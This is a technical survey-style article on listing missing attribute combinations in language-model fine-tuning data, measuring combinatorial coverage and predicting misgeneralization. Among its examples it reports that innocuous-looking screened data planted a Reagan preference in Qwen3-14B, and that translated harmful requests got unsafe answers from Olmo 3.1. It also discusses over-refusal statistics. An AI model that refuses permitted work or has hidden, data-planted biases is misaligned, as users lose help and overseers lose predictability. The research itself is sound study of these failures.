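# Missing attribute combinations in fine-tuning and preference data as predictors of misgeneralization

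## Missing combinations in fine-tuning data

Fine-tuning further trains a general text-predicting model on example prompts and responses so that it follows requests, declines some of them and answers in a certain manner. Each example has a topic, a language, a form of request and a desired response, and no dataset contains every combination of these. Researchers study whether anyone can list the missing combinations beforehand, and whether such a list predicts where the trained model will go wrong.

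*Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), the paper that introduced the explanation tool LIME, gives a small example of this problem from image recognition. The researchers trained a classifier to distinguish wolves from huskies, using 20 photographs they had picked by hand so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 more images, the classifier predicted "wolf" when there was snow or a light background at the bottom of the picture and "husky" otherwise, regardless of the animal's colour, position or pose.

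The researchers had deliberately made the classifier bad to see whether people would notice. They showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a graduate course in machine learning. Eight predictions were right, and the two wrong ones were for a wolf without snow and a husky with snow. Ten students trusted the classifier, and 12 mentioned the snow or background as a possible cue. After seeing which parts of each image LIME identified as driving the prediction, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned the snow. The experiment was too small and artificial to show how often such errors happen, but it clearly shows their cause.

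LIME shows that the classifier used the snow, but not why. Lanus, Lee and Freeman (2024), in *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing*, trace the error to the training images, which lacked huskies in snow and wolves in towns. In a table of the 20 images by animal and presence of snow, two of the four cells are empty. All the wolf images and none of the husky images have snow, so a classifier that has learned to detect snow scores as well in training as one that has learned to recognize wolves. Checking each value separately would not have revealed the missing combinations, since huskies, wolves, snowy scenes and snowless ones all appear.

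The same table works for text. An *attribute* is a property of a training example, such as its language (English, Welsh) or the desired response (refuse, comply). A *combination* is a set of values for two or more attributes in one example. Welsh with refuse is a two-way combination, and Welsh with refuse on a medical topic is a three-way one. A *cell* is the table's slot for one combination, and it may be empty. A *gap* is a cell whose combination could occur in use but which has no training examples, or fewer than a stated minimum. Someone has to judge what could occur in use. For example, an empty cell for spoken requests to a text-only model is not a gap. *Misgeneralization* is behaviour that fits the training examples but is wrong on inputs unlike them, as with the snow rule.

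### From pretrained model to assistant

A language model begins with pretraining, in which it learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a huge body of text. Olmo 3, a model family from the Allen Institute for AI, is a useful example here because the institute publishes the data for every stage of training. The institute pretrained the 32-billion-parameter version on 5.5 trillion tokens (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, *Olmo 3*, 2025). A pretrained model has broad linguistic competence and knowledge of the world. Post-training then teaches it to follow instructions and behave helpfully (*When Data is the Algorithm*, 2025).

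Post-training usually starts with instruction tuning, also called supervised fine-tuning. Developers collect prompts paired with model answers and train the model to imitate the answers. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) defines the quantity that this training makes as small as possible. For a dataset of $N$ examples it comes to

$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{k=1}^{n_i}\log p\,(w_{i,k} \mid q_i,\ w_{i,1},\dots,w_{i,k-1})$$

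where $q_i$ is the prompt of example $i$, $w_{i,k}$ is token number $k$ of its desired response, $n_i$ is the length of that response in tokens, and $p$ is the probability the model gives to the token after the prompt and the tokens before it. The average runs over the $N$ examples and nothing else. A combination with no examples adds no term to it, so whatever the model does there is a by-product of what it learned from other examples or in pretraining.

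The next stage uses preference data, which consists of pairs of responses to a prompt, marked with which one is better. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI's InstructGPT paper, set out the classic sequence. After supervised fine-tuning, the researchers trained a reward model on human preferences to score responses. They then used reinforcement learning to adjust the language model towards writing responses that the reward model scored higher. Human labellers preferred the outputs of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

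Developers have since varied the training process. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the model directly on the preference pairs, without a separate reward model. Olmo 3 goes through instruction tuning, then DPO, then reinforcement learning on tasks that include maths and code, where a program can check the answer. Developers still use learned reward models for tasks without such a check. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open post-training recipe, uses an openly available reward model for open-ended quality instead of training its own. A gap in one group's preference data can therefore affect a model whose developers collected no preference data.

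Developers train models to refuse harmful requests by mixing pairs of harmful prompts and safe refusals into the ordinary instruction data. Citing earlier experiments, *Discern Truth from Falsehood* reports that making about 5% of the data refusal pairs is often enough to get safe responses to roughly 95% of harmful prompts. The trained model can still refuse harmless requests (over-refusal) or comply with harmful ones (under-refusal). Because this small share of the data has to cover every topic, language and phrasing in which a harmful request might arrive, combinations of these attributes are more likely to be missing from the refusal examples than from the ordinary ones.

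### Why the data comes from separate sources

The instruction-tuning mix for Olmo 3 Instruct, the version for general chat, contains 2,152,112 prompts from 22 sources. Four of the sources are for maths, three for coding, three for safety, one for multilingual prompts and one for tool use; another consists of 69 hard-coded prompts. Dividing the data by domain is sensible, because someone who can check a proof has no special skill in judging whether a request about chemicals is dangerous. To decide on a mix, Ettinger and colleagues took a base of 100,000 examples, added data from one domain at a time and compared benchmark scores. This measures how much each domain's data helps, but not how the model handles prompts that combine two domains.

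In *Chunky Post-Training*, Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) call the pieces of post-training data "chunks", each with its own behavioural purpose, and warn that developers may not audit the assembled whole. They add that the data shows that a behaviour should occur but rarely shows the full range of situations in which it should or shouldn't. For example, a chunk of refusals has many examples of refusing, but there may be no chunk with the cases that would show where refusing should stop or where else it should apply.

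The Olmo 3 mix shows how a combination of attributes can end up rare. The three safety sets make up 5.1% of the prompts and the multilingual set 4.6%. If safety prompts and multilingual prompts overlapped only by chance, about 5,100 would be both. Nothing in the way developers assemble such a mix ensures that much overlap, and there are practical reasons for it to be smaller. *How I Aligned Your Model* (Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag, 2026) describes existing safety datasets as heavily centred on English. Recruiting native speakers for such sensitive work is slow and expensive, and machine translation misses locally specific harms. Language models that could generate the missing prompts often refuse, because the content is harmful by design. Every developer faces these obstacles, so different developers' datasets are likely to lack the same combinations.

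### Three kinds of absence

People use "missing data" for several different shortages. The invented counts below, each row a dataset of 1,000 examples, keep them apart.

| | English, comply | English, refuse | Welsh, comply | Welsh, refuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value never seen | 500 | 500 | 0 | 0 |
| Values never seen together | 450 | 450 | 100 | 0 |
| Spurious correlation | 450 | 450 | 99 | 1 |

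If a value such as Welsh never appears in the fine-tuning data, a list of the languages in the data is enough to reveal the gap. *Change is Hard* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), which compares 20 training methods on 12 datasets, uses the term "attribute generalization" for the task where a value has zero probability in training but more than zero in use. A model fine-tuned without Welsh must rely on what it learned about the language in pretraining.

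When two values each appear in the data but never together, the gap is harder to spot, because only a cross-table shows it. Mahajan, Pezeshki and colleagues (2024), in *Compositional Risk Minimization*, call this compositional shift and define it by two conditions. First, every value that occurs in use also occurs in training, but some combinations do not. Second, the inputs for any given combination have the same distribution in training and in use, and only the frequencies of the combinations change. Their running example is Waterbirds, a collection of bird pictures labelled by type of bird (waterbird or landbird) and background (water or land). They train on three of the four groups and hold back waterbirds on land until the test.

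In its usual form Waterbirds illustrates a spurious correlation instead, a link between an attribute and an outcome that holds in the training data but not in general. All four groups are present, but of 4,795 training images the largest group has 3,498 and the smallest 56. Yang and colleagues state the condition as

$$p_{\text{train}}(a \mid y, x_{\text{core}}) \gg p_{\text{train}}(a \mid x_{\text{core}})$$

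where $a$ is the attribute (the background), $y$ is the label (the type of bird) and $x_{\text{core}}$ stands for the features that really mark the label. In training, knowing the label makes the background far more predictable; in use it does not. A model can therefore get most training pictures right from the background alone. A search for empty cells finds nothing wrong here, and whether 56 images count as a gap depends on the minimum somebody has set.

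The remedies also differ, because a developer can give 56 rare images extra weight in training, but weighting can't provide evidence about a combination that has no examples. The husky data has both problems, since wolves and snow were perfectly correlated, which left some combinations of animal and background without any examples.

### Two claims that can fail separately

The case for studying gaps rests on the claims that people can measure them and that the measured gaps predict failures.

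Checking for missing combinations fails when nobody thinks of the attribute that matters. Someone who sorted the 20 husky and wolf photographs by animal and pose might have found no combination missing. In a more troubling case, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026, *From Data to Behavior*) fine-tuned Qwen3-14B on text that human annotators and language models had screened so that it appeared unrelated to Ronald Reagan. The share of the model's answers naming Reagan as a favourite leader rose from 9.4% to 98.4%. Neither a keyword search of the data nor a reading by GPT-4o had predicted any shift. It is hard to see which readable attribute would have revealed the problem.

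An accurate count of missing combinations can still fail to predict misgeneralization. *Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?* (2026) reports training image generators on some combinations of colour and shape and testing them on the rest, with about 15,000 training images each time. The generators drew 38.4% of the unseen combinations correctly when trained on a quarter of the possible combinations, and 100% when trained on three quarters. When the attributes were size and shape, the generators got the size right only 72.3% of the time at the same three-quarters coverage, a difference that the count alone could not have predicted. The paper attributes this result to the fact that one numeric size takes up a different area on the canvas for different shapes. This is an *interaction*, meaning that the effect of one attribute on the right answer depends on the value of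 another.

*Diagnosing Compositional Generalization in Sequential Robot Tasks* (2026) finds that robot policies trained on sparse sets of tasks can fail on new combinations of instructions even when each instruction value occurred in training. Fine-tuning on a few demonstrations with broader coverage helped substantially, which suggests that the robots already had the skills but lacked a reliable way to choose among them. The evidence from language models is mixed so far. Neuwinger and colleagues found that Olmo 3.1 32B gave unsafe answers to none of a set of harmful requests in English but to 13.7% of them in translation. In smaller models, however, refusal training carried over to 16 languages absent from the new data.

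### What an early forecast would save

Training the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Think, the version that reasons at length before answering, took about 56 days on a cluster of 1,024 GPUs. Ettinger and colleagues estimate the cost at $2.75 million, assuming $2 per GPU-hour. Post-training took about nine of those days. The team ran instruction tuning at four learning rates in parallel, each on 256 GPUs for 36 hours, before DPO and reinforcement learning. A developer who finds a gap in the instruction data after these stages may have to repeat them.

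According to Murray and colleagues, developers typically discover the full range of a model's failures only after deployment, when different people use it in different ways. Testing before release helps less than it could, because a team that did not think to write harmful requests in Welsh for the training data probably did not write them for the test set either.

Wang and colleagues also call checks after training reactive and costly, and they propose a forecast that needs no training run. Their method averages a base model's internal activations over the candidate data, adds that average back in while the model answers test questions, and records how the answers change. On one dataset this took 449 seconds of GPU time, compared with 2,519 for fine-tuning. On Qwen3-14B the method predicted the right direction of change for three of four preferences, but it predicted 22.0% for Reagan when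 the true figure was 98.4%. For New York City it predicted a rise from 75.8% to 83.0%, but fine-tuning cut the figure to 3.4%.

Counting attribute combinations is a way to forecast misgeneralization without running the model. A person or another model must first label the examples, which is expensive for two million prompts. But the count shows which combinations are missing, so a developer who trusts the forecast knows which examples to write.

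## Labelling prompts and responses with attributes

Prompts and responses come as plain text, without labels like the weather and time of day that a company can record with each clip of driving video. There is no agreed list of attributes for text, so developers have to choose their own. Counting examples can reveal only missing combinations of the attributes they choose, and labelling errors can hide a missing combination even when the attributes are well chosen.

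### Fixed categories

In *Fixing It in Post*, Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues (2025) used the Magpie framework to label two open instruction-tuning datasets. The Tülu 3 dataset, built for a model family from the Allen Institute for AI, has 0.94 million examples, and SmolTalk has about 1.1 million. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model put each example into one of 12 task categories and rated its difficulty and quality. The labels also covered language and safety, and the team added its own label for whether a conversation has one turn or several.

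The added attribute revealed that the Tülu 3 dataset, unlike SmolTalk, has almost no multi-turn maths. Maths makes up 36% of the Tülu 3 data and multi-turn conversations 5%, so about 17,000 examples would be both if the two attributes were independent.

A fixed list also makes datasets comparable. *When Data is the Algorithm* applied the same task categories to five open preference datasets and found that information seeking made up 50.8% of one and none of another.

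Attribute lists for harm can be much shorter. *Qwen-Scope* (2026), a report on tools for the Qwen models, takes its safety examples from WildJailbreak, a corpus designed to cross two attributes. Each request is harmful or harmless, and either direct or worded like an attempt to trick the model. All four combinations occur, including harmless requests that look like attacks, which can teach a model where to stop refusing. The two attributes don't cover topic or language.

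Some examples get no label. In *CLIVO* (2026), GPT-5.2 labelled 10,000 examples by task, content, format and difficulty, and 9,555 of the outputs were valid. Djuhera and colleagues kept failures below 3%, partly by enlarging the context window to fit long conversations. If failures cluster in long conversations, counting the labels will show gaps there that aren't in the data.

### Tags written by a language model

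A fixed list leaves out any attribute its makers did not expect. In *#InsTag*, Lu, Yuan and colleagues (2023) had ChatGPT write its own tags for the intentions behind each query in a group of open datasets. ChatGPT produced over 100,000 different tags. Dropping those used fewer than 20 times left 8,541, and merging spelling variants and near-synonyms reduced the number to 6,587. The team also merged tags that nearly always occurred together, such as "loop" and "for loop", using 1,772 rules that each held at least 99% of the time.

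The tags were meant for choosing diverse training data, and they worked well for that. A 13-billion-parameter LLaMA model fine-tuned on 6,000 selected examples scored 6.44 out of 10 on MT-Bench, a test of chat quality. Vicuna, fine-tuned from the same model on 125,000 examples, scored 6.39.

InsTag's clean-up makes gaps harder to find. It removes a tag with 19 uses, and in a large collection of photographs like the wolves and huskies, its merging rule would combine "wolf" with "snow", so the table would lose its empty cell for wolves without snow. InsTag also tags only queries, so it can't record whether the desired response was a refusal.

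Estimates of tag accuracy vary widely. GPT-4 found no wrong tags in 96.1% of a sample of InsTag's query labels. *From Tags to Trees* (Niu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested the smaller model that Lu and colleagues trained to reproduce InsTag's tags. On 100 examples, that model found 45% of the reference concepts, and 25% of its tags were correct. Niu and colleagues' own tagger found 76% of the concepts, and 82% of its tags were correct. Missed tags matter more for combinations. If misses are independent, a tagger that finds 76% of concepts records both concepts in a pair 58% of the time and all three in a triple 44% of the time.

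### Scoring examples against a goal

Developers usually have a particular use in mind. *Diagnosing Capability Gaps in Fine-Tuning Data* (Asgari Taghanaki, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) derives the attributes from that use with GoalCover, a Microsoft method.

The developer supplies a dataset and a goal, such as a medical question-answering system for clinicians. A language model generates clarifying questions, for example about which specialties the system should cover, and turns the answers into subgoals. Each subgoal must be a single capability that does not overlap with the others. GPT-4o or GPT-4.1 then scores every example against every subgoal, from 0 (irrelevant) to 1 (directly demonstrates the capability), and writes an explanation. The dataset's score for subgoal $s$ is the average over all $N$ examples:

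$$\bar{A}(s) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} A(x_i, y_i, s)$$

where $A$ is the score for prompt $x_i$ and response $y_i$. If the average falls below a threshold, another model call condenses the explanations for the low scores into a description of what is missing. The developer receives this report with recommendations, such as adding cardiology cases, and the system can also generate examples to fill the gap.

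The team validated the scoring on three datasets of 5,000 legal, 5,000 coding and 1,000 medical examples. They wrote the subgoals themselves, deleted examples containing certain keywords ("cardiac" and "ECG" for cardiology) and compared the scores before and after the deletions.

| Deleted content | Examples kept | Matching subgoal, before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bills about money | 25.4% | 0.577 | 0.400 | −30.8% |
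| Bills about healthcare | 47.0% | 0.232 | 0.022 | −90.6% |
| Machine-learning code | 96.2% | 0.090 | 0.076 | −15.5% |
| Web code | 91.4% | 0.141 | 0.128 | −9.0% |
| Cardiology questions | 93.6% | 0.068 | 0.050 | −26.3% |
| Drug questions | 90.3% | 0.048 | 0.039 | −19.4% |

The score for the matching subgoal fell the most in all six tests. Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues report an average fall of 25.6%, against 2.1% for the other subgoals, although the plain average of the six rows is 31.9%. This is good evidence that the scores respond to missing topics, but weaker evidence that they respond to subtler gaps, because a keyword search could have found the topics missing in these tests.

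The score also measures a skill's share of the data rather than the number of examples. When the team deleted the bills about money, the score for healthcare terminology rose from 0.232 to 0.281, although the team had added no healthcare examples. If a dataset of 10,000 examples had 100 perfect examples of a rare skill and the rest were irrelevant, the skill would score 0.01, and GoalCover would report a gap even if 100 examples were plenty.

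In a separate test, the team trained Qwen-3-14B to summarize financial reports, and another model graded the summaries from 1 to 5. Training on all 9,216 examples gave a score of 3.77. Keeping only the 4,375 that fitted the subgoals gave 4.12, and adding synthetic examples to those gave 4.20. Most of the gain came from removing examples, which cannot fill a gap in the data. Adding the synthetic examples raised the overall score by 0.08, but in a breakdown by ten kinds of input, it raised the score on one kind, left three unchanged and lowered six.

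GoalCover checks each subgoal separately. A medical dataset could therefore score well on cardiology and on drug information without containing any questions about drugs for heart patients. A developer could add that combination as a subgoal, but would have to think of it first. Every example already has a stored score for each subgoal, so a developer could instead count the examples that score at least 0.6 on both cardiology and drug information. The validation did not test this use of the scores.

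### Matching a training set to deployment

*Test-Time Coverage* (Chang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) describes TTCov, an NVIDIA method for driving data that starts from recordings of the place where the car will drive. A model captions each video clip, and further model calls break the captions into short propositions, such as "pedestrian crosses crosswalk" and "road is wet". The method merges propositions with the same meaning and adds them to a list that a language model has drafted from general knowledge of driving.

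The method then computes each proposition's share of all the propositions found in the deployment clips, $p^\star(L)$, and picks training clips one at a time so that their shares, $\hat{p}_S(L)$, come as close as possible. The measure of distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p^\star \,\|\, \hat{p}_S) = \sum_{L} p^\star(L)\,\log\frac{p^\star(L)}{\hat{p}_S(L)}$$

The penalty grows without limit as a needed proposition's share of the training data approaches zero, so it strongly discourages leaving one out. A proposition that appears in no deployment clip gets zero weight, no matter how dangerous the situation it describes.

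When each method selected as many clips as a hand-curated training set contained, TTCov covered 80% of the deployment propositions and random selection covered 67%. A driving model trained on TTCov's clips scored 24.4 on a test of difficult scenes, compared with 24.7 for the hand-curated set and 20.2 for random selection. The best rival method scored 23.6, and its gap from TTCov is within the variation between training runs. Closer matching did not always help. When Chang and colleagues gave rare propositions extra weight, the divergence rose from 0.15 to 0.21, but the driving score improved to 26.2.

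TTCov takes its standard from a sample of deployment data, while GoalCover takes it from the developer's description of what the model is for. The definition of a gap requires evidence of what occurs in use, and the sample provides some. But TTCov also counts each attribute separately. A training set can have the right shares of wet roads and crossing pedestrians without including a clip of a pedestrian crossing a wet road.

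### Features from internal activations

A sparse autoencoder is a small network trained to rebuild a language model's internal activations from a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once. Many of these features track a recognizable concept. In *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025) used these features to label text. They ran each document through Llama 3.3 70B and recorded which of about 61,500 described features became active anywhere in it. A language model wrote each description by comparing phrases that activate the feature with phrases that do not.

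Unlike GoalCover and TTCov, this method does look at pairs. For features $i$ and $j$, Jiang and colleagues computed the normalized pointwise mutual information,

$$\mathrm{NPMI}(i,j) = \frac{\log\dfrac{p(i,j)}{p(i)\,p(j)}}{-\log p(i,j)}$$

where $p(i)$ is the share of documents with feature $i$ and $p(i,j)$ the share with both. The value is 1 for features that only occur together, 0 for independent ones, and approaches −1 for features that never meet. To skip obvious pairs such as "dog" and "pet", the team kept only those whose descriptions were dissimilar.

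As a test, they mixed 10 texts with planted correlations, such as between Croatian and heavy emoji use, into 990 ordinary ones. The method recovered the correlations, while a language model that read the same texts found them only some of the time, depending on the order of the texts.

In 10,000 examples of the Tülu 3 data, the method linked maths, lists and LaTeX formatting in prompts with the word "hope" in responses. The responses contained the phrase "I hope it is correct", which the trained model had picked up. Few people would have listed "has a character" as an attribute for maths data, but prompts with several parts and a character in the story triggered the phrase, even for some coding questions.

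However, the search was for pairs that occur together too often. About 1.9 billion pairs are possible, and a great many will be absent from 10,000 documents by chance, so ranking the absent pairs would mostly produce noise.

Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Less is Enough*, use the features to look for gaps in training data, one feature at a time. They take the task-relevant features active in a large reference collection and compute the share also active in the training data. In their toxicity-detection experiments, this share correlated with performance at 0.95. The number of missing features depends on the cut-off the researchers choose for how active a feature must be to count as present.

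*Qwen-Scope* counts a safety feature as covered once a single example activates it. Examples generated for particular features reached 99.74% coverage. Fine-tuning Qwen3-8B on 4,000 of these examples and 4,000 ordinary safety examples gave a safety accuracy of 77.75%, compared with 71.75% for 8,000 ordinary examples. The whole gain came from fewer refusals of harmless requests, which fell from 34.5% to 20.5%. Compliance with harmful requests rose slightly, from 22% to 24%.

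### When labelling errors fill an empty cell

If 5,000 examples have attribute A and none of them has attribute B, a tagger with a 1% false positive rate for B will label about 50 of them as having both, so the missing combination will appear to be present in the data.

The tagger's overall accuracy doesn't reveal these errors. If another 5,000 examples really have B and the tagger finds them all, 5,000 of its 5,050 reports of B are right. Its precision is 99%, even though every report in the cell that matters is wrong.

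A minimum count helps only if it is higher than the expected number of errors. The table assumes that the tagger catches every real case of B.

| Real examples of the pair | Tagger's count | With a minimum of 20 | With a minimum of 100 | Reading every flagged example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | filled | gap | finds 0 |
| 30 | 80 | filled | gap | finds 30 |
| 100 | 149 | filled | filled | finds 100 |

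A minimum of 20 examples per cell misses the gap, while a minimum of 100 catches it but also flags a cell with 30 real examples, even though 30 may be enough. The right minimum also depends on the size of the group, because the same tagger would produce 500 false reports with 50,000 examples of A.

A developer can settle whether any of the 50 flagged examples is real by reading them, which takes one person an hour or two. This is simpler than subtracting the expected errors, which requires knowing the error rate precisely. If a hand check of 1,000 examples without B finds 10 false reports, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.5% to 1.8%, or about 25 to 90 false reports among the 5,000.

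Reading the flagged examples cannot reveal cases of B that the tagger missed. If a random sample of 300 unflagged examples contains no cases of B, up to about 1% of all unflagged examples, or about 50, could still have it. But missed cases mostly lower the count in a well-filled cell without emptying it, so they harm a search for gaps less than false positives do.

### Choosing the attributes

A missing combination can't show up in the counts unless every attribute that defines it has been labelled. For example, the gap in multi-turn maths was not visible until Djuhera and colleagues added a label for turns.

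Sensible pruning can also hide gaps in the data. TTCov's clean-up removes colours and clothing from descriptions of pedestrians, on the grounds that a car should avoid hitting people whatever they are wearing. But the method's starting list includes advice to expect pedestrians in dark clothes at night. After the clean-up, counting attributes can't show whether the training clips include such pedestrians.

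With too many attributes, nearly every cell is empty. Lu and colleagues pooled 306,044 examples that had 6,398 different tags between them, which makes about 20 million possible pairs. An example with four or five tags contains six to ten pairs. If every example had that many, at least 85% of the cells would be empty, even if no pair repeated. Most of these empty cells would be of no interest, and nobody could go through all 17 million to find the ones that matter.

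One way to handle this is to group the tags. Niu and colleagues arrange theirs in a tree, with "matrix decomposition" under "linear algebra", for example. They built the tree to select training data, but a developer could also use it to count examples by broad category first, then split only the cells that contain any. If a broad cell is empty, so is every narrower cell inside it, but a broad cell with examples may still contain empty narrower ones.

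A model may use an attribute that nobody thought to label. Sparse autoencoders widen the search, but their features depend on the data used to train them. Jiang and colleagues used sparse autoencoders from Goodfire, a company that had removed many features related to harmful content, so the remaining features probably give the poorest coverage of the attributes most needed to find safety gaps. In some cases, such as the text that made a model favour Reagan, there may be no readable attribute to label.

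## Counting which combinations are present

Once every example has labels, a dataset is a table with one row per example and one column per attribute, and a program can count the combinations in it. Most of the measures used to do this come from software testing, where engineers decide which program settings to test together. The measures differ in how many examples a combination needs to count as present and in which combinations count as possible, so the same dataset can score 79% by one measure and 26% by another.

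### A worked example

Suppose a developer labels fine-tuning examples with four attributes: topic (cooking, medicine, law, chemistry), language (English, Spanish, Welsh), request form (question, command, story) and desired response (comply, refuse). "Story" means the request comes inside a piece of fiction. A full cell is a combination that specifies all four attributes, so there are 4 × 3 × 3 × 2 = 72 full cells. The 200 examples in this invented dataset fall into ten of these cells.

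| Topic | Language | Request form | Desired response | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooking | English | Question | Comply | 60 |
| Cooking | Spanish | Command | Comply | 20 |
| Cooking | Welsh | Question | Comply | 5 |
| Medicine | English | Question | Comply | 40 |
| Medicine | Spanish | Story | Refuse | 10 |
| Law | English | Command | Comply | 25 |
| Law | Spanish | Question | Comply | 10 |
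| Chemistry | English | Question | Refuse | 15 |
| Chemistry | Spanish | Command | Refuse | 10 |
| Chemistry | Welsh | Story | Refuse | 5 |

A *t-way combination* fixes $t$ of the attributes and ignores the rest. Four attributes form six pairs, and the cells for those pairs add up to 53. They also form four triples, with 102 cells. Combinatorial coverage is the share of possible t-way combinations that appear in the data:

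$$CC^t(D) = \frac{|D^t|}{|U^t|}$$

$D^t$ is the set of t-way combinations in dataset $D$, and $U^t$ is the set of all possible ones. The 200 examples contain 42 of the 53 pairs (79%), 38 of the 102 triples (37%) and 10 of the 72 full cells (14%). Policy coverage, a term from work on preference data, is a different idea.

| Attributes | Possible pairs | Present | Missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topic, language | 12 | 10 | medicine–Welsh, law–Welsh |
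| Topic, form | 12 | 9 | cooking–story, medicine–command, law–story |
| Topic, response | 8 | 5 | cooking–refuse, law–refuse, chemistry–comply |
| Language, form | 9 | 7 | English–story, Welsh–command |
| Language, response | 6 | 6 | none |
| Form, response | 6 | 5 | story–comply |

The overall score can hide one badly filled table. *Combinatorial Coverage Difference Measurement* (Kuhn, Raunak and Kacker, 2021), a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), therefore also reports the lowest coverage of any single group of attributes. In the invented data, the group with the lowest coverage is topic with response, which has 5 of its 8 combinations.

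### Why the desired response has to be an attribute

All 30 chemistry examples are refusals, so a model could learn to refuse everything about chemistry, including homework questions, and still match every example. A developer would find the missing pair, chemistry–comply, only by including the desired response as a column. Chemistry appears in all three languages and all three request forms, so a developer who counted only the attributes of the request would find 26 of 33 pairs, with none of the chemistry pairs missing, and might conclude that chemistry was the best-covered topic.

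Researchers differ on whether to include the outcome when counting combinations. In *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing*, Cody, Lanus and colleagues count a model's outputs as attributes along with its inputs. In *Assessing and Remedying Coverage for a Given Dataset*, Asudeh, Jin and Jagadish (2018) leave the outcome out. For example, they examined whether a dataset of criminal records had enough people of each sex, race and age for a model to predict reoffending. Their approach makes sense for a question about who is represented. For refusals, it would hide any topic or language that always gets the same response, which is what a developer is looking for.

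### Comparing training data with use

A developer who has a sample of real requests can compare the two sets directly. Lanus, Freeman and colleagues (2021) proposed the measure for this, which the literature calls set difference combinatorial coverage. The coverage difference is the share of combinations in dataset $A$ that are absent from dataset $B$:

$$CD^t(A, B) = \frac{|A^t \setminus B^t|}{|A^t|}$$

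Suppose the sample from use has four requests. The model should answer a chemistry question in English and a medical question in Welsh, follow a cooking command in English, and refuse a legal question in Spanish. Together, the requests contain 22 different pairs of attribute values. Three of these pairs (chemistry–comply, medicine–Welsh and law–refuse) never occur in the training data, so the difference is 3/22, or about 14%.

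In the other direction, 23 of the 42 training pairs are absent from the sample, a difference of 55%. This larger number is less worrying, because it may mean that the training data has material nobody needs, or only that four requests are a small sample. A coverage difference between two datasets is therefore ambiguous unless the direction is given.

Every pair of attributes in the cooking request appears in the training data, but no training example combines cooking, English and a command. With $t = 3$, the measure would count this combination as missing.

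If the developer uses a sample, they don't have to list every possible combination, but rare combinations will probably be missing from it. Logs of real requests record only what a model did, so someone has to decide the desired response to each request before counting. The measure also doesn't account for how often each combination occurs, unlike compound divergence, which compares frequencies.

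### How many examples make a combination present

Adding just four examples to the 200 would raise pair coverage from 79% to 100%:

- a medical command in Welsh, with compliance
- a legal request inside a Welsh story, with a refusal
- a cooking request inside an English story, with a refusal
- a chemistry request inside an English story, with compliance

The data would then have 30 chemistry refusals and one chemistry answer. A single story is unlikely to teach a model to answer chemistry questions.

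Lanus, Lee and colleagues (2025) propose measuring how often combinations occur as well as whether they do. They explain that many software faults are deterministic, so a test set needs to contain the combination that triggers a fault only once to reveal it, whereas a model learns from repetition, and one occurrence may not change its behaviour.

The simplest version sets a minimum count $m$ and accepts only cells that reach it:

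$$CC^t_m(D) = \frac{|\{c \in U^t : n(c) \geq m\}|}{|U^t|}$$

where $n(c)$ is the number of examples in cell $c$. The score falls quickly as the minimum rises.

| Minimum per pair | Pairs that reach it | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42 of 53 | 79% |
| 10 | 35 of 53 | 66% |
| 30 | 14 of 53 | 26% |

Asudeh and colleagues take the minimum of 30 from a rule of thumb in statistics, and also cite advice from survey research to collect 20 to 50 people from each minor subgroup. They say their own experiments agreed with the rule. There is no reason for fine-tuning to require the same number, because a survey needs enough people to estimate an average, while a fine-tuning set needs enough examples to change a model already trained on a great deal of other data.

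A single minimum also treats every combination as equally important. Cheng, Huang and Yasuoka (2018), in *Quantitative Projection Coverage for Testing ML-enabled Autonomous Systems*, let experts give each attribute value a whole-number weight. The number of examples that a cell needs, $r(c)$, is the product of the weights of its values. Weighted k-projection coverage (their $k$ is the $t$ used here) is then

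$$\frac{\sum_{c} \min\big(n(c),\, r(c)\big)}{\sum_{c} r(c)}$$

with both sums running over all possible cells that fix $k$ attributes. Examples beyond the required number earn nothing, so 60 easy cooking questions cannot make up for a missing refusal.

Suppose "refuse" has weight 10 and every other value has weight 1. Each pair that includes a refusal then needs ten examples and every other pair needs one, for a total of 143. Welsh–refuse has five of the ten examples it needs. Chemistry–refuse has 30, but only ten count. Cooking–refuse and law–refuse add nothing to the score. The dataset scores 109/143, or 76%.

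Partial credit improves on a fixed minimum because it counts a cell with nine examples as better covered than an empty one. One weakness is that the weights are assigned to single values rather than to pairs. A developer who especially wants chemistry–comply examples can raise the weight of chemistry or of comply, but either change also raises the requirement for other pairs that include that value. Cheng and colleagues also allow adding the weights or taking the largest, but neither solves this problem.

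### The most general description of what is missing

A developer can't tell from a percentage what to write next, and a full list of empty cells is too long to be useful. Even in this tiny example, the list would have 137 entries: 11 pairs, 64 triples and 62 full cells. Most are redundant because they are narrower cells inside a missing pair such as chemistry–comply.

Asudeh and colleagues list only the broadest combinations that have too few examples. They write a combination as a *pattern*, with a value for some attributes and a blank for the others. A pattern is a *maximal uncovered pattern* if it has fewer examples than the minimum, but replacing any one of its values with a blank gives a pattern that reaches the minimum. "Chemistry, any language, any form, comply" qualifies when the minimum is one, because the data has examples of chemistry and examples of compliance but none that combine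 the two. Listing this one pattern replaces listing six empty triples and nine empty full cells.

With a minimum of one, 26 maximal uncovered patterns account for all 137 entries. Eleven are the missing pairs. The other 15 are triples whose three pairs are all present, which a count of pairs would never reveal. Two of these combine medicine with a language and a response:

- medicine, English, refuse
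- medicine, Spanish, comply

The data has medical examples in both languages and with both responses. But all 40 English examples have compliant responses and all ten Spanish ones have refusals, so a model could learn to refuse medical requests because they are in Spanish. In this case, the most important gap appears only in the counts of triples.

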